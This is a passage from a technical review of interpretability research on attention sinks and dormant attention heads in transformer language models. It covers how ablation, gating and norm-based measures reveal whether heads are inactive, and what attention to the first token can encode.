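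*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found no such regularity in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in video and audio as well as text. The model was tested on AVHBench, which checks whether audio makes a model report sights that aren't in the video, or video makes it report sounds that aren't in the audio. The paper gives figures for six heads, listed below with the changes on each half of the test.

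| Head (layer, number) | Attention to the sink | Imagined sights | Imagined sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| 18, 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| 11, 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| 14, 12 | 0.75 | −1.32% | −0.44% |
| 16, 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| 24, 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |

Removing the head with the most attention on the sink did the second-most damage, which refutes the claim that every head with a high sink score is dispensable. The result is much weaker evidence about the typical sink head, because the researchers picked these six heads from a sweep over individual heads to illustrate both directions, and some of the smaller changes could be chance.

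The paper takes the result as a sign that the sink's value vector has a function of its own. But removing a head doesn't test that, because it also removes whatever the head reads from other tokens. A head with an average sink weight of 0.75 still gives a quarter of its attention to other tokens. For example, it might attend only to the sink at three positions out of four and do something important at the fourth.

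### Why there is no single number

To count dispensable heads, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied the output of every head in a model by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and adjusted all the gates together to make the correct answers to a task as likely as possible. This method does not use attention maps or output norms.

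A gate near 1 doesn't prove that a head is useful, since it may simply have had no reason to close. So they fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. Call the results $G^+$ and $G^-$. A head that helps keeps its gate open both times, and one that interferes has it closed both times. If the head makes no difference, its gate goes wherever the push sends it, and the product

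$$G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$$

is close to 1. They called a head irrelevant to a task if this product was at least 0.5.

In four Llama 3 models, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems, 64.6% to commonsense questions and 39.0% to maths. These shares are several times larger than 12%, and the difference in method explains much of the gap. Fitting the gates jointly to one narrow task finds a set of heads that is sufficient for that task, whereas thresholding a simple score removes heads in order of their scores, whether or not the task needs them.

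The lower figure for maths is consistent with the drop in GSM8K performance in *Garbage Attention*. If maths uses more of a model's heads than answering short questions does, a count based on short questions will overestimate how many heads can be removed.

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds, and the heads that counted as irrelevant also varied between fits. For the syntax problems, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads were helpful in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5% were helpful in all ten. The model evidently has many overlapping sets of heads that can perform the task, and it needs a particular head only when the alternatives are unavailable. The majority vote among identical heads in the first section is a smaller example of the same redundancy. For maths, between 18% and 38% of heads were helpful in every fit, so there seems to be less redundancy.

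A head that a trained model can do without may still become useful if it is retrained. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that 31% to 44% of heads in the BLOOM family of language models attend almost entirely to the BOS token. The paper describes resetting and retraining such heads rather than taking the usual step of pruning them. This raised the number of working heads in one model from 242 to 379 out of 384.

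## Can a head be inactive on one text and active on another?

A head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B looks switched off when the model reads Wikipedia articles. Nearly every token attends to the first one. When the model reads code from GitHub, the same head attends to many different tokens. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, the researchers set this head's output to zero on both kinds of text. The model's predictions became significantly worse on the code and barely changed on the articles. (The paper counts from zero and calls it head 25, apart from one place that says 26.)

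A researcher who used only Wikipedia prompts would see a solid first column in the head's attention map, and ablation would confirm that the model can do without the head on that text. The researcher would be wrong to extend either finding to code.

Other heads in the same layer show different patterns. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is dormant on some texts and active on others, but the difference doesn't follow the split between articles and code, so sorting texts by source would not reveal what activates it.

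### A task that needs a head only occasionally

To find out how such heads arise, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a set of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But "t", "e" and the space are triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so "at" is always followed by "a".

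Predicting what follows an ordinary character requires only that character, so the feedforward part can do it alone. Predicting what follows a trigger requires the character before the trigger, which only attention can supply. A transformer with one layer and one head learned to attend to the previous position at triggers. At ordinary characters, the head attended mostly to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector.

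Zeroing the head did not affect predictions after ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. Zeroing the feedforward part instead made predictions after ordinary characters nearly random, while copying still worked much better than chance. The head is therefore active at some characters and dormant at others, and it can switch several times within a line.

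### How the sink and its small value vector reinforce each other

Take an ordinary character $v$, and suppose that the feedforward part already gives the correct log-probabilities $\log p_v$ for the next character. Let $\alpha$ be the attention score of the BOS token, let $\beta$ be its value vector, and set the scores of the other $M$ tokens to zero. If character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times and its value vector adds $\xi_k$ to the score of $k$, the model's scores for the next character are

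$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k\, \xi_k\, e_k}{e^{\alpha} + M},$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in the place of character $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The fraction is the head output. Since $\log p_v$ is already correct, the prediction gets worse if the head favours some characters over others. Training can reduce the damage by raising $\alpha$, which moves weight to the BOS token, or by making $\beta$ harmless.

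Each change encourages the other. If $\beta$ is harmless, a higher $\alpha$ always helps, and the paper proves that $\alpha$ grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$, where $t$ is training time. The weight left on other characters shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so training a hundred times longer cuts it to about a tenth. If $\alpha$ is large, training pushes $\beta$ towards a vector that adds the same amount to every character's score, which doesn't change the prediction. If $\beta$ starts with random values, this vector is about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or an eighth, as long as the initial $\beta$.

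During training, both kinds of prediction became nearly perfect within the first 1,000 steps. The BOS token's attention score kept rising long after that, and its value vector kept shrinking. The head became more dormant at ordinary characters even though the predictions could barely improve.

The proof doesn't show that a sink has to form, because it holds either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ fixed while the other changes and assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. When both can change, training can also stop at a small $\alpha$, with a $\beta$ that exactly cancels what the head copies from the other characters. The trained models still ended up with a large $\alpha$, probably because character counts vary between texts, so no single $\beta$ can cancel what the head copies in every text.

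Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink is unavoidable in a similar task. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding BOS, at one trigger position and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model does this with an error close to zero, its attention weight on BOS must be close to one at every position except the trigger.

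The argument is that the head uses the same value vectors for both purposes. Suppose it leaves a tenth of its weight on an ordinary token at a position where it should output zero. That token's value vector must then be close to zero. (Ran-Milo considers short texts to rule out the possibility that contributions from several tokens cancel.) But at the trigger, the head has to average those same value vectors, and it can't recover the tokens' content if they are nearly zero. So where the head should output zero, it has to put its weight on a token that it never needs to copy.

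For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink forms at some position in at least one layer. The theorem also depends on softmax. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, so it can solve Ran-Milo's task with no weight on the BOS token. Models with ReLU attention learned both this task and Bigram-Backcopy without forming a sink.

We should therefore expect a bright first column from a softmax head with a precise function that it rarely has to perform. Real heads don't need to output exactly zero, but some come close to the toy case. Barbero and colleagues describe the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B as a real-world example of Bigram-Backcopy. In the text they examined, the head's value vector was shortest for the BOS token, where the head attends by default, and longest for the apostrophe that activates it.

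The account of training is less certain to hold for large models. In OLMo 7B, sink weights and value vectors developed much as the toy model predicts. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found heads that went from dormant to active during pretraining, a change they consider unlikely if sinks and small value vectors only strengthen each other. Their measure compares a head's output with the average in its layer, so some of these heads may have changed category because the other heads in the layer changed.

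### One head with several functions

Another head in the model that completes docstrings changes its behaviour with the text. Head 1.4, in the second of the model's four layers, seemed to attend to recent tokens at one point in the docstring prompts and to act as an induction head at another. A separate 2023 study therefore examined it on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data of web text and code.

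The researchers collected about 5 million rows from the head's attention maps, each showing where one position attends. They labelled a row if one behaviour, or a recognised mixture, accounted for at least 95% of its attention. The most common label was attention to a few previous tokens. The next most common categories were "inactive", meaning attention to the BOS token and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and rows that fitted no label. The token at the attending position didn't determine the behaviour alone. For example, when that token was a new line followed by three spaces, about 87% of the rows fitted no label, and the rest fell into several categories.

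The researchers then wrote prompts for three behaviours of the head: acting as an induction head, attending from the start of an indented line to an earlier line with deeper indentation, and attending to the previous token. At one position at a time, they made the head attend only to the BOS token, as it does when inactive. The table shows the effect at the position where the behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first | Average probability of the correct token |
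|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

At each of the other positions, the same replacement lowered the probability by less than five percentage points in the induction prompts and by a negligible amount in the others. One head is therefore essential to three different predictions, each of which depends on what the head does at a single position.

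The small effects elsewhere don't prove that the head was inactive there, because the researchers measured only one prediction per prompt and the head may have contributed to predictions at other positions. They also designed the prompts to bring out the three behaviours, so the results don't show how often the model depends on the head in ordinary text. The "inactive" label is based only on the attention maps, not on the length of the head's output.

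### Induction heads with nothing to repeat

Induction heads can also look inactive on some texts. In a two-layer model with 16 heads, the induction heads often attend to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared before. In the "Dursley" example, an induction head would do this at the first "D". If a prompt contains no repeated tokens, an induction head's attention map may show only a bright first column.

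To measure how much induction heads matter, researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from unrelated texts. The model's loss rose by a third, from 0.160 to 0.213, measured only at tokens where continuing a repeated sequence tends to help. On text with little repetition, the same test would probably make the heads seem almost unnecessary.

### Neurons that turn a head down

A head's attention to the BOS token at a given position depends on its query there, and earlier layers can change that query. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found individual neurons that do this. A neuron is a unit of a feedforward part. It computes one number from the residual stream, its activation $a$, and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ back to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, this changes the BOS token's score in a later head by

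$$a \,\frac{(W_Q w)\cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d_k}} ,$$

where $k_1$ is the BOS token's key. If $(W_Q w)\cdot k_1$ is large and positive, a higher activation moves the head's attention to the BOS token.

Gurnee and colleagues used this product to find candidate neurons in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium. They tested a layer 4 neuron that had the highest score for a head in layer 5 by removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input only. At positions where the neuron had been active, the head then attended less to the BOS token and its output vector was longer. They call this neuron an attention deactivation neuron and show five more neurons that make heads more or less active.

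A modest increase in the BOS token's attention score can greatly shrink a head's output. Suppose a head gives the BOS token half of its attention, and a neuron adds 2 to that token's score. The BOS token's weight rises to 0.88, leaving 0.12 for all the other tokens, down from 0.50. If the BOS token's value vector is negligible, the head's output shrinks to about a quarter of its former length. That assumption is reasonable in this model, where the median head's output from the BOS token is 19.4 times shorter than its output from other tokens.

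The experiment measured attention and output length rather than the model's predictions, so it doesn't show how much the switching affects them. It does show that a head's activity at one position can depend on a feature that an earlier layer detected there, even though the head's weights stay the same.

### Changes in the head and changes in the measure

Some apparent switching comes from the way researchers measure inactivity. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured inactive heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct as three web texts grew longer. The number of heads that counted as inactive by first-token weight kept falling. But a longer text has more tokens that can receive attention, and OLMo-2 models also use sinks later in the text, so a head's first-token weight can fall even if its output stays small. The share of heads that counted as inactive by output norm fluctuated while the texts were short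 and then settled.

The layers identified by first-token weight in this model also change from one benchmark to another, but with the layer-normalised output norm, each layer's share of inactive heads stayed much the same. Individual heads may still have switched between active and inactive, since different heads can make up the same share.

The share of removable heads also varied with the benchmark, averaging 12.2% on MMLU, 14.5% on WinoGrande and 21.4% on PIQA. WinoGrande and PIQA may hide some of the damage from removing heads because they have only two possible answers per question, while MMLU has four. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of heads identified by first-token weight was 1.0% on MMLU and 31.3% on PIQA.

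### Labelling heads from a few prompts

"Inactive" describes a head at a particular position in a text. Researchers can call a head inactive on a whole text after checking every position, and on a kind of text after checking many examples. Calling it inactive in general is a claim about every text the model might read, which a few prompts can't support.

It can take hundreds of prompts to find out whether a head is ever active. Suppose a head is active on one text in a hundred. If we choose twenty texts at random, there is an 82% chance that the head is inactive on all of them. We would need about 300 texts for a 95% chance of seeing it active at least once. Twenty variations on one template are a worse test than twenty random texts, because they may all lack the same trigger.

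Averages can also hide rare activity. A head that attends elsewhere at one position in a hundred can still have an average first-token weight of 0.99. The lowest first-token weight across many positions is more informative because it drops sharply if the head attends elsewhere even once. Researchers can then read the text around that position to see what the head responds to.

Labels for active heads have a similar problem. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the non-sink attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve named operations, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of that attention, so a single label would leave out most of it.

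If a head writes almost nothing at every position of the prompts for one task, it is reasonable to call it inactive and leave it out of the circuit for that task. It is a mistake to reuse that label for other tasks. Three researchers using different prompts could call head 1.4 an induction head, a previous-token head and an inactive head, and each could support the label with attention maps.

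## When does attention to the first token carry information?

The amount of attention a head gives the first token can carry information even when that token is always the same. A BOS token's value vector doesn't depend on the text, so a head that always gives it the same weight just adds a constant. But if a head gives it a weight of 0.9 at one position and 0.3 at another, it writes three times as much of that vector where the weight is 0.9, and later layers can use the difference.

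Write $c = W_O v_1$, so that the BOS token's contribution at position $i$ is $A_{i1}\,c$. If a later neuron or head takes the dot product of the residual stream with some vector $r$, this contribution adds

$$r \cdot (A_{i1}\, c) = A_{i1}\,(r \cdot c),$$

a number proportional to the attention weight. The vector $c$ can be quite short, provided $r$ picks it out from everything else in the stream. If $c$ is exactly zero, this term disappears, but the weight still scales whatever the head writes from the other tokens.

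### Position

If a head gives every token the same score, each row of its attention map is uniform, and the attention weight from position $i$ to the first token is $1/i$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses this to prove that a transformer without positional encodings can recover each token's position. In the proof, one entry of the value vector is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others, so the head outputs $1/i$, which the feedforward layer converts to $i$. Later heads can then make attention depend on distance, because a query containing $(1, -i)$ and a key containing $(j, 1)$ have the dot product $j - i$, which falls by one with every step back.

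The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training finds them. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) had already found that trained models acquire position information in their first few layers, and conjectured that causal attention lets them count the tokens they can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different source, the similarity of nearby embeddings. A weight of $1/i$ also distinguishes positions poorly late in a text, since it differs by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

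A head in the docstring-completion model does something similar, although this model also has positional embeddings. In the example prompt, the last line ends with ":param", and head 1.4 attends to the tokens that followed ":param" earlier, "load" and "size". A simple induction head would attend to both equally, but head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the more recent one, as the task requires.

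The researchers first suspected the positional embeddings. They swapped those of "load" and "size" in the input to head 1.4, but its attention didn't change much. Swapping the embeddings of the whole lines gave similar results. They then examined head 0.4, in the layer below, whose scores are nearly constant. Its largest weight by far is on the BOS token, and this weight shrinks at later positions. When they swapped head 0.4's attention pattern between the two positions, head 1.4 preferred "load" to "size".

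For example, if the BOS token scores 3 in head 0.4 and every other token scores 0, the BOS weight is 0.41 at position 30 and 0.34 at position 40. If "load" is at position 30 and "size" at position 40, the residual stream at "load" contains more of the vector $c$. Head 1.4 could then favour the later line by giving lower scores to keys that contain more of $c$. The swap exchanged whole rows of the pattern, so it doesn't separate the BOS weight from the smaller weights on other tokens, but the BOS weight is the largest part of what changed.

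Head 0.4 is also easy to miss. The researchers consider it essential to the circuit, but it didn't stand out when they patched in outputs from prompts with different words. Its output depends mainly on a token's position, which was the same in both prompts.

### How many tokens match

The weight on the first token can also encode a count. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the BOS token and to every copy of the current token, and very low scores to everything else. If there are $w$ copies, the BOS token's weight is $1/(1+w)$. In the word "hello", with one token per letter and no causal mask, this weight is 1/2 at "h", "e" and "o" and 1/3 at each "l".

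*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), which introduces a programming language for describing what transformers compute, suggests that separator and BOS tokens may help heads count. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights, uses the same method. One head computes $x = 1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the number of positions being counted, and the next feedforward layer recovers $w = 1/x - 1$.

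Training can find this solution too. *Thinking Like Transformers* describes a model with a single head that learned to count the copies of each token in texts starting with a BOS token. It reached 100% accuracy, with an attention map that matched the hand-written program. The model depends entirely on this head to count, even though the head always attends partly to the first token. Without a BOS token, the program needs two heads, and trained models averaged 99.9% accuracy with two heads and 91.9% with one.

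Head 1.2 of the docstring model seems to use the BOS token in much the same way. At an argument name in the function definition, the head attends to the name itself and to the BOS token. When the name appears again in the docstring, the head splits its attention between the BOS token and both copies of the name, so the BOS token gets less. If all the attention scores were equal, the BOS token's weight would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

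The researchers varied how head 1.2 divided its attention among these three tokens and found that only the amount going to the BOS token affected performance. This is probably because the two copies of a name have similar value vectors, so it hardly matters which of them the head attends to. Changing how much head 1.2 attended to BOS from "size" in the docstring changed how strongly head 3.0, which copies the answer, attended to that word. The researchers concluded that head 1.2 helps keep head 3.0 from attending to names in the docstring, so the model is less likely to repeat "size" when the correct answer is "files".

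The effect is small. Patching head 1.2 changed the logit difference, which averages 0.5 on this task, by these amounts:

| Where the researchers patched head 1.2 | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| "load" or "size" in the docstring | −0.12 |
| "load" or "size" in the definition | +0.05 |
| "files" in the definition | −0.20 |

The directions of the patching effects fit the explanation. If the head draws attention towards names in the definition, patching it should hurt at the right answer, "files", and help slightly at the wrong ones. Whether such a head is detected depends on the measure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeated the docstring analysis with an automatic search that drops connections whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The search missed head 1.2 when it measured changes in the model's whole set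 of predictions, but found it when it used the logit difference.

### How much evidence an induction head has

The weight on the BOS token can also shape a prediction directly, without a later layer reading it. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the last few. Say an induction head finds $N$ earlier places where the same few tokens occurred, $N(m)$ of them followed by token $m$, and the BOS token counts as much as $b$ matches. If we ignore partial matches, the head in their construction predicts

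$$p(m) = \frac{b/|V| + N(m)}{b + N}, \qquad A_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{b}{b+N},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of different tokens. This is a standard statistical correction for small samples, which acts as if each token had already been seen a few times.

With four possible tokens and $b = 4$, a head that finds two matches, both followed by "a", gives the BOS token a weight of 0.67 and "a" a probability of 0.50. With twenty matches, all followed by "a", the BOS weight falls to 0.17 and the probability rises to 0.88. Without the BOS token, the head would give "a" a probability of 1 in both cases. A bright first column in this head's attention pattern means that it has found few matches, and the attention on the BOS token keeps its predicted probabilities from being too extreme.

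D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models with a BOS token matched the best possible predictor on sequences that required exactly this correction. Language models may not get the full benefit, because their heads add to the scores that softmax later turns into probabilities, whereas the head in the construction outputs the probabilities directly. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the only remaining effect would be to reduce the other tokens' contribution.

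### When the first token is an ordinary word

All these examples rely on a fixed first token. GPT-2 prompts often start with an ordinary word, and Qwen models don't add a BOS token automatically, so a bright first column may mean that a head is reading that word. Suppose a GPT-2 prompt starts with "Mary", and a head that copies names attends to position 1. The attention map looks the same whether the head is about to write "Mary" or has nothing to copy and is using position 1 as a sink.

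In many heads, the first token attracts attention mainly because of its position, not because of which word it is. As described earlier, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the pull towards position 1 in GPT-2 to the model's positional encoding. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also finds that the sink, which usually falls on the first token, doesn't depend on meaning. The paper describes training models with a fixed token inserted at a chosen position. When this token was near the start, for example in second position, it became the sink. When it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink.

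In already trained models, the sink can depend more on a particular token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the BOS token several places into the text moves the sink with it in Llama and Mistral models. Replacing the BOS token at the start with a random uncommon token suppresses the sink there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that almost any token could become the sink in first position, but most of the exceptions were rare characters, so the two findings needn't conflict.

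Putting a neutral token in front of the prompt helps separate the two possibilities. If the bright column stays on "Mary", which is now in second position, the head is probably reading the name. If it moves to the new token, position 1 was probably a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) recommends dedicated sink tokens for a related reason, to keep the real first word from absorbing unused attention.

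*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* notes that a fixed instruction at the start of every prompt can replace the BOS token as a reference point for position. But the first column shows attention only to the instruction's first token. If the instruction is "Translate this into French", the vector at "Translate" can't contain "French", because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. A head that needs the target language has to attend to a later token.

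### The direction of the sink's value vector

A sink's value vector is usually short, but its direction isn't random. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the cosine between the first token's value vector and those of other tokens in the same head. The median cosine was about −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models. For pairs of other tokens, the median was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. The value vectors of ordinary tokens therefore share a direction to some extent, and the sink's value vector points slightly against it.

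These small cosines understate how far the sink opposes the shared direction. If many value vectors have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ with their average. If the sink has a cosine of $-s$ with each of them, its cosine with the average is about $-s/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is about −0.32 for $\rho = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$.

Mudarisov and colleagues interpret the pattern as a learned subtraction, in which a head that attends to the sink also removes a little of what its value vectors usually have in common. It removes more as the sink's attention weight grows. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only geometric. They didn't test whether reversing the direction of the sink's value vector changes the model's predictions.

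*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* comes closer to testing whether the sink carries information. When the researchers rotated the outputs of heads at other positions towards the sink's value vector, scores on the three parts of an audio and video test rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These gains are small, but they suggest that the direction can be useful to the model. The researchers also set the largest entry of the sink's key vector to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points on two other tests. They took this as evidence that the key carries functional information, but the drop could equally come from redirecting attention throughout a model that had learned to rely on a sink.

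### Can the first token store information about the text?

In an unmodified language model with a causal mask, the vector at position 1 can't contain anything about the rest of the text, because that position attends only to itself in every layer. This applies to vision-language models too if a fixed BOS token comes before the image. Claims that sinks store information about the input must therefore be about another kind of sink or a modified model.

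Vision transformers have no causal mask, so their sinks can gather information from the whole image. Fesser and colleagues showed that a sink can pass on such information. They trained a small model without a mask to add a rotated copy of one token's vector to every position, and one layer learned to attend mostly to that token, whose value vector was as long as those of other tokens. But in the pretrained vision model described earlier, the shared update was much the same for every image.

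Vision-language models often take their image tokens from a vision transformer, which has already mixed information across patches. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* cites earlier work in which sinks inherited from the vision transformer carried a coarse summary of the image. The language model's causal mask can't remove information that is already in those tokens.

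Sinks later in a text can also attend to everything before them. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, argue that such sinks mark groups of tokens. In their example, a two-layer model has to average the numbers after a separator, which can appear anywhere in the sequence. In the first layer, numbers after the separator attend to it and receive a large value in one entry. The second layer then attends only to numbers with that mark. The separator's value vector is fixed, so the information lies in which tokens received it. In the language model Phi-3 Medium, they found a head with two sinks. The head's outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and the groups were still visible many layers later. They suggest this explains later sinks, and leave the first token to the earlier explanations. If every token attends heavily to the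 first one, they all get the same mark, so the mark doesn't distinguish between them.

Measurements on text-only models agree with the argument from the mask. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* tested whether a simple classifier could recover a text's topic from the vectors at different positions in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The classifier did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. The positions where it succeeded received very little attention, about 0.003 to 0.006 in the Mistral examples, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the sink in Qwen.

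*BOS Summary* changes the mask so that the first token can store information. In one chosen layer, the BOS token can attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it. The rest of the mask and the model's weights stay the same. Later tokens then attend to a BOS token that contains some information about the prompt. To check this, the researchers tried to match each BOS vector to its prompt among 500 candidates, and succeeded up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

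The change improved average scores on four tests in both kinds of model. Here are the results with the same step-by-step prompt in both conditions:

| Model | Input | Normal mask | BOS can see the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | images and text | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | images and text | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | images and text | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | images and text | 72.7 | 73.9 |
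| Llama-3.1-8B | text only | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | text only | 68.0 | 70.8 |

The gains with images are about as large as the variation between runs, so their consistency is more convincing than any single gain. The text-only gains are larger, but part of Llama's gain comes from a reading test where the step-by-step prompt had lowered the score from 83.3 to 78.6, and the new mask brought it back to 84.0. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions, which they then excluded from the results.

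*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports a much smaller effect from a similar change, which opened the mask for sink tokens from the layer where sinks first appear until just before the last layer. Head outputs at the sink positions barely changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.25 points. This is probably because the sink's vector already had a few very large entries by then, so normalisation shrank anything new to almost nothing. If so, information has to reach the first token before it becomes a sink.

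Storing information in the BOS token also makes the first column of the attention map fainter. The token's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, where scores improved most. The improvement in Llama was therefore probably due more to the information in the BOS token than to the drop in attention to it.

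## What do attention weights leave out?

An attention weight sets how much of a vector a head copies. It doesn't show the vector's length or direction, what the other heads write, or why the head attended to that position. Any of these can make an attention map misleading about whether a head is inactive.

### The length of what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple correction called norm-based analysis. Instead of the weight alone, it measures the length of everything the head adds on account of token $j$:

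$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V),$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 counts as 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 3 counts as 0.6.

They applied this to BERT, using the same 992 Wikipedia passages in which Clark and colleagues had found so much attention to separator tokens. The weights were again high for separators, punctuation and the special token that starts each input, but the lengths showed that all of these contributed little. For separators, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for the starting token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else.

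This supports the no-op reading more directly than the gradients of Clark and colleagues did, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors themselves.

BERT also copies less from common words than from rare ones because common words have shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but almost no correlation with its attention weight (0.06).

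Attention weight is a decent guide to how much an ordinary token contributes. In an average BERT head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths is only 22% of their mean, so a token with three times the weight of another will usually contribute more. Some heads vary much more, including one in layer 2 where the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. Weights are least reliable for special tokens, which produce the bright columns in attention maps.

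Norm-based analysis can also mislead, because the lengths of individual contributions don't show whether those contributions cancel. If one token contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but the head writes nothing. The length of the sum shows whether a head writes little. This is close to the output norm that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found to be a better guide to removable heads than first-token weight.

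### The direction of what it writes

Even the length of the whole output is only a proxy for its effect. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the model scores two names by taking the dot product of the stream with (1, 1) for "Mary" and with (1, −1) for "John". Here is what two possible head outputs do to the scores:

| Head output | Length | Score of "Mary" | Score of "John" | Logit difference |
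|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The first output is ten times longer but doesn't help the model choose between the names. The second raises the probability of "Mary" over the other name from 50% to 65%.

In general, a later component that reads the stream through a vector $r$ receives

$$r \cdot h_i = \lVert r \rVert\, \lVert h_i \rVert \cos\theta$$

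from the head, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is never more than 1, so a very short output can't have a large effect unless some later component amplifies it heavily. A long output guarantees nothing. A small output norm is therefore better evidence that a head is inactive than a large one is that it is active.

The example leaves out normalisation, which allows a long vector to shrink everything else in the stream even if no later computation uses that vector's direction. Say the stream is (0, 0.3) and the model divides it by its length before computing the scores. The logit difference is then 2. If a head adds (3, 0), the stream becomes (3, 0.3), which normalises to roughly (1, 0.1), and the logit difference drops to 0.2.

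*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example in a real model of why the direction of a head's output matters. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small picks the next name after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (indirect object identification). Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Movers, attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its score. Two others, the Negative Name Movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10), also attend to names but lower their scores.

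Attention maps don't show which heads help the model answer correctly and which work against it. To check what these heads write, "Interpretability in the Wild" multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's OV matrix and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For the Name Movers, the name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. For the negative heads, it was among the top five 98% of the time when the sign of the matrix was reversed.

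Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer some evidence that direction matters more widely. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then took 81 later components, mostly single neurons or directions, and computed from the weights alone how well the direction each one reads matches the direction the main neurons write. The better the match, the more a component's effect on the verdict changed when they altered the main neurons, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. The match is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. However, they picked these components for their connection to words about truth, and few are whole heads, so the result supports the idea that direction matters but doesn't provide a way to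 score heads.

### When other heads compensate or cancel

Although the three Name Movers write the answer, removing all of them at once reduced the logit difference between the two names, normally 3.56, by only 5%. Wang and colleagues removed the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people.

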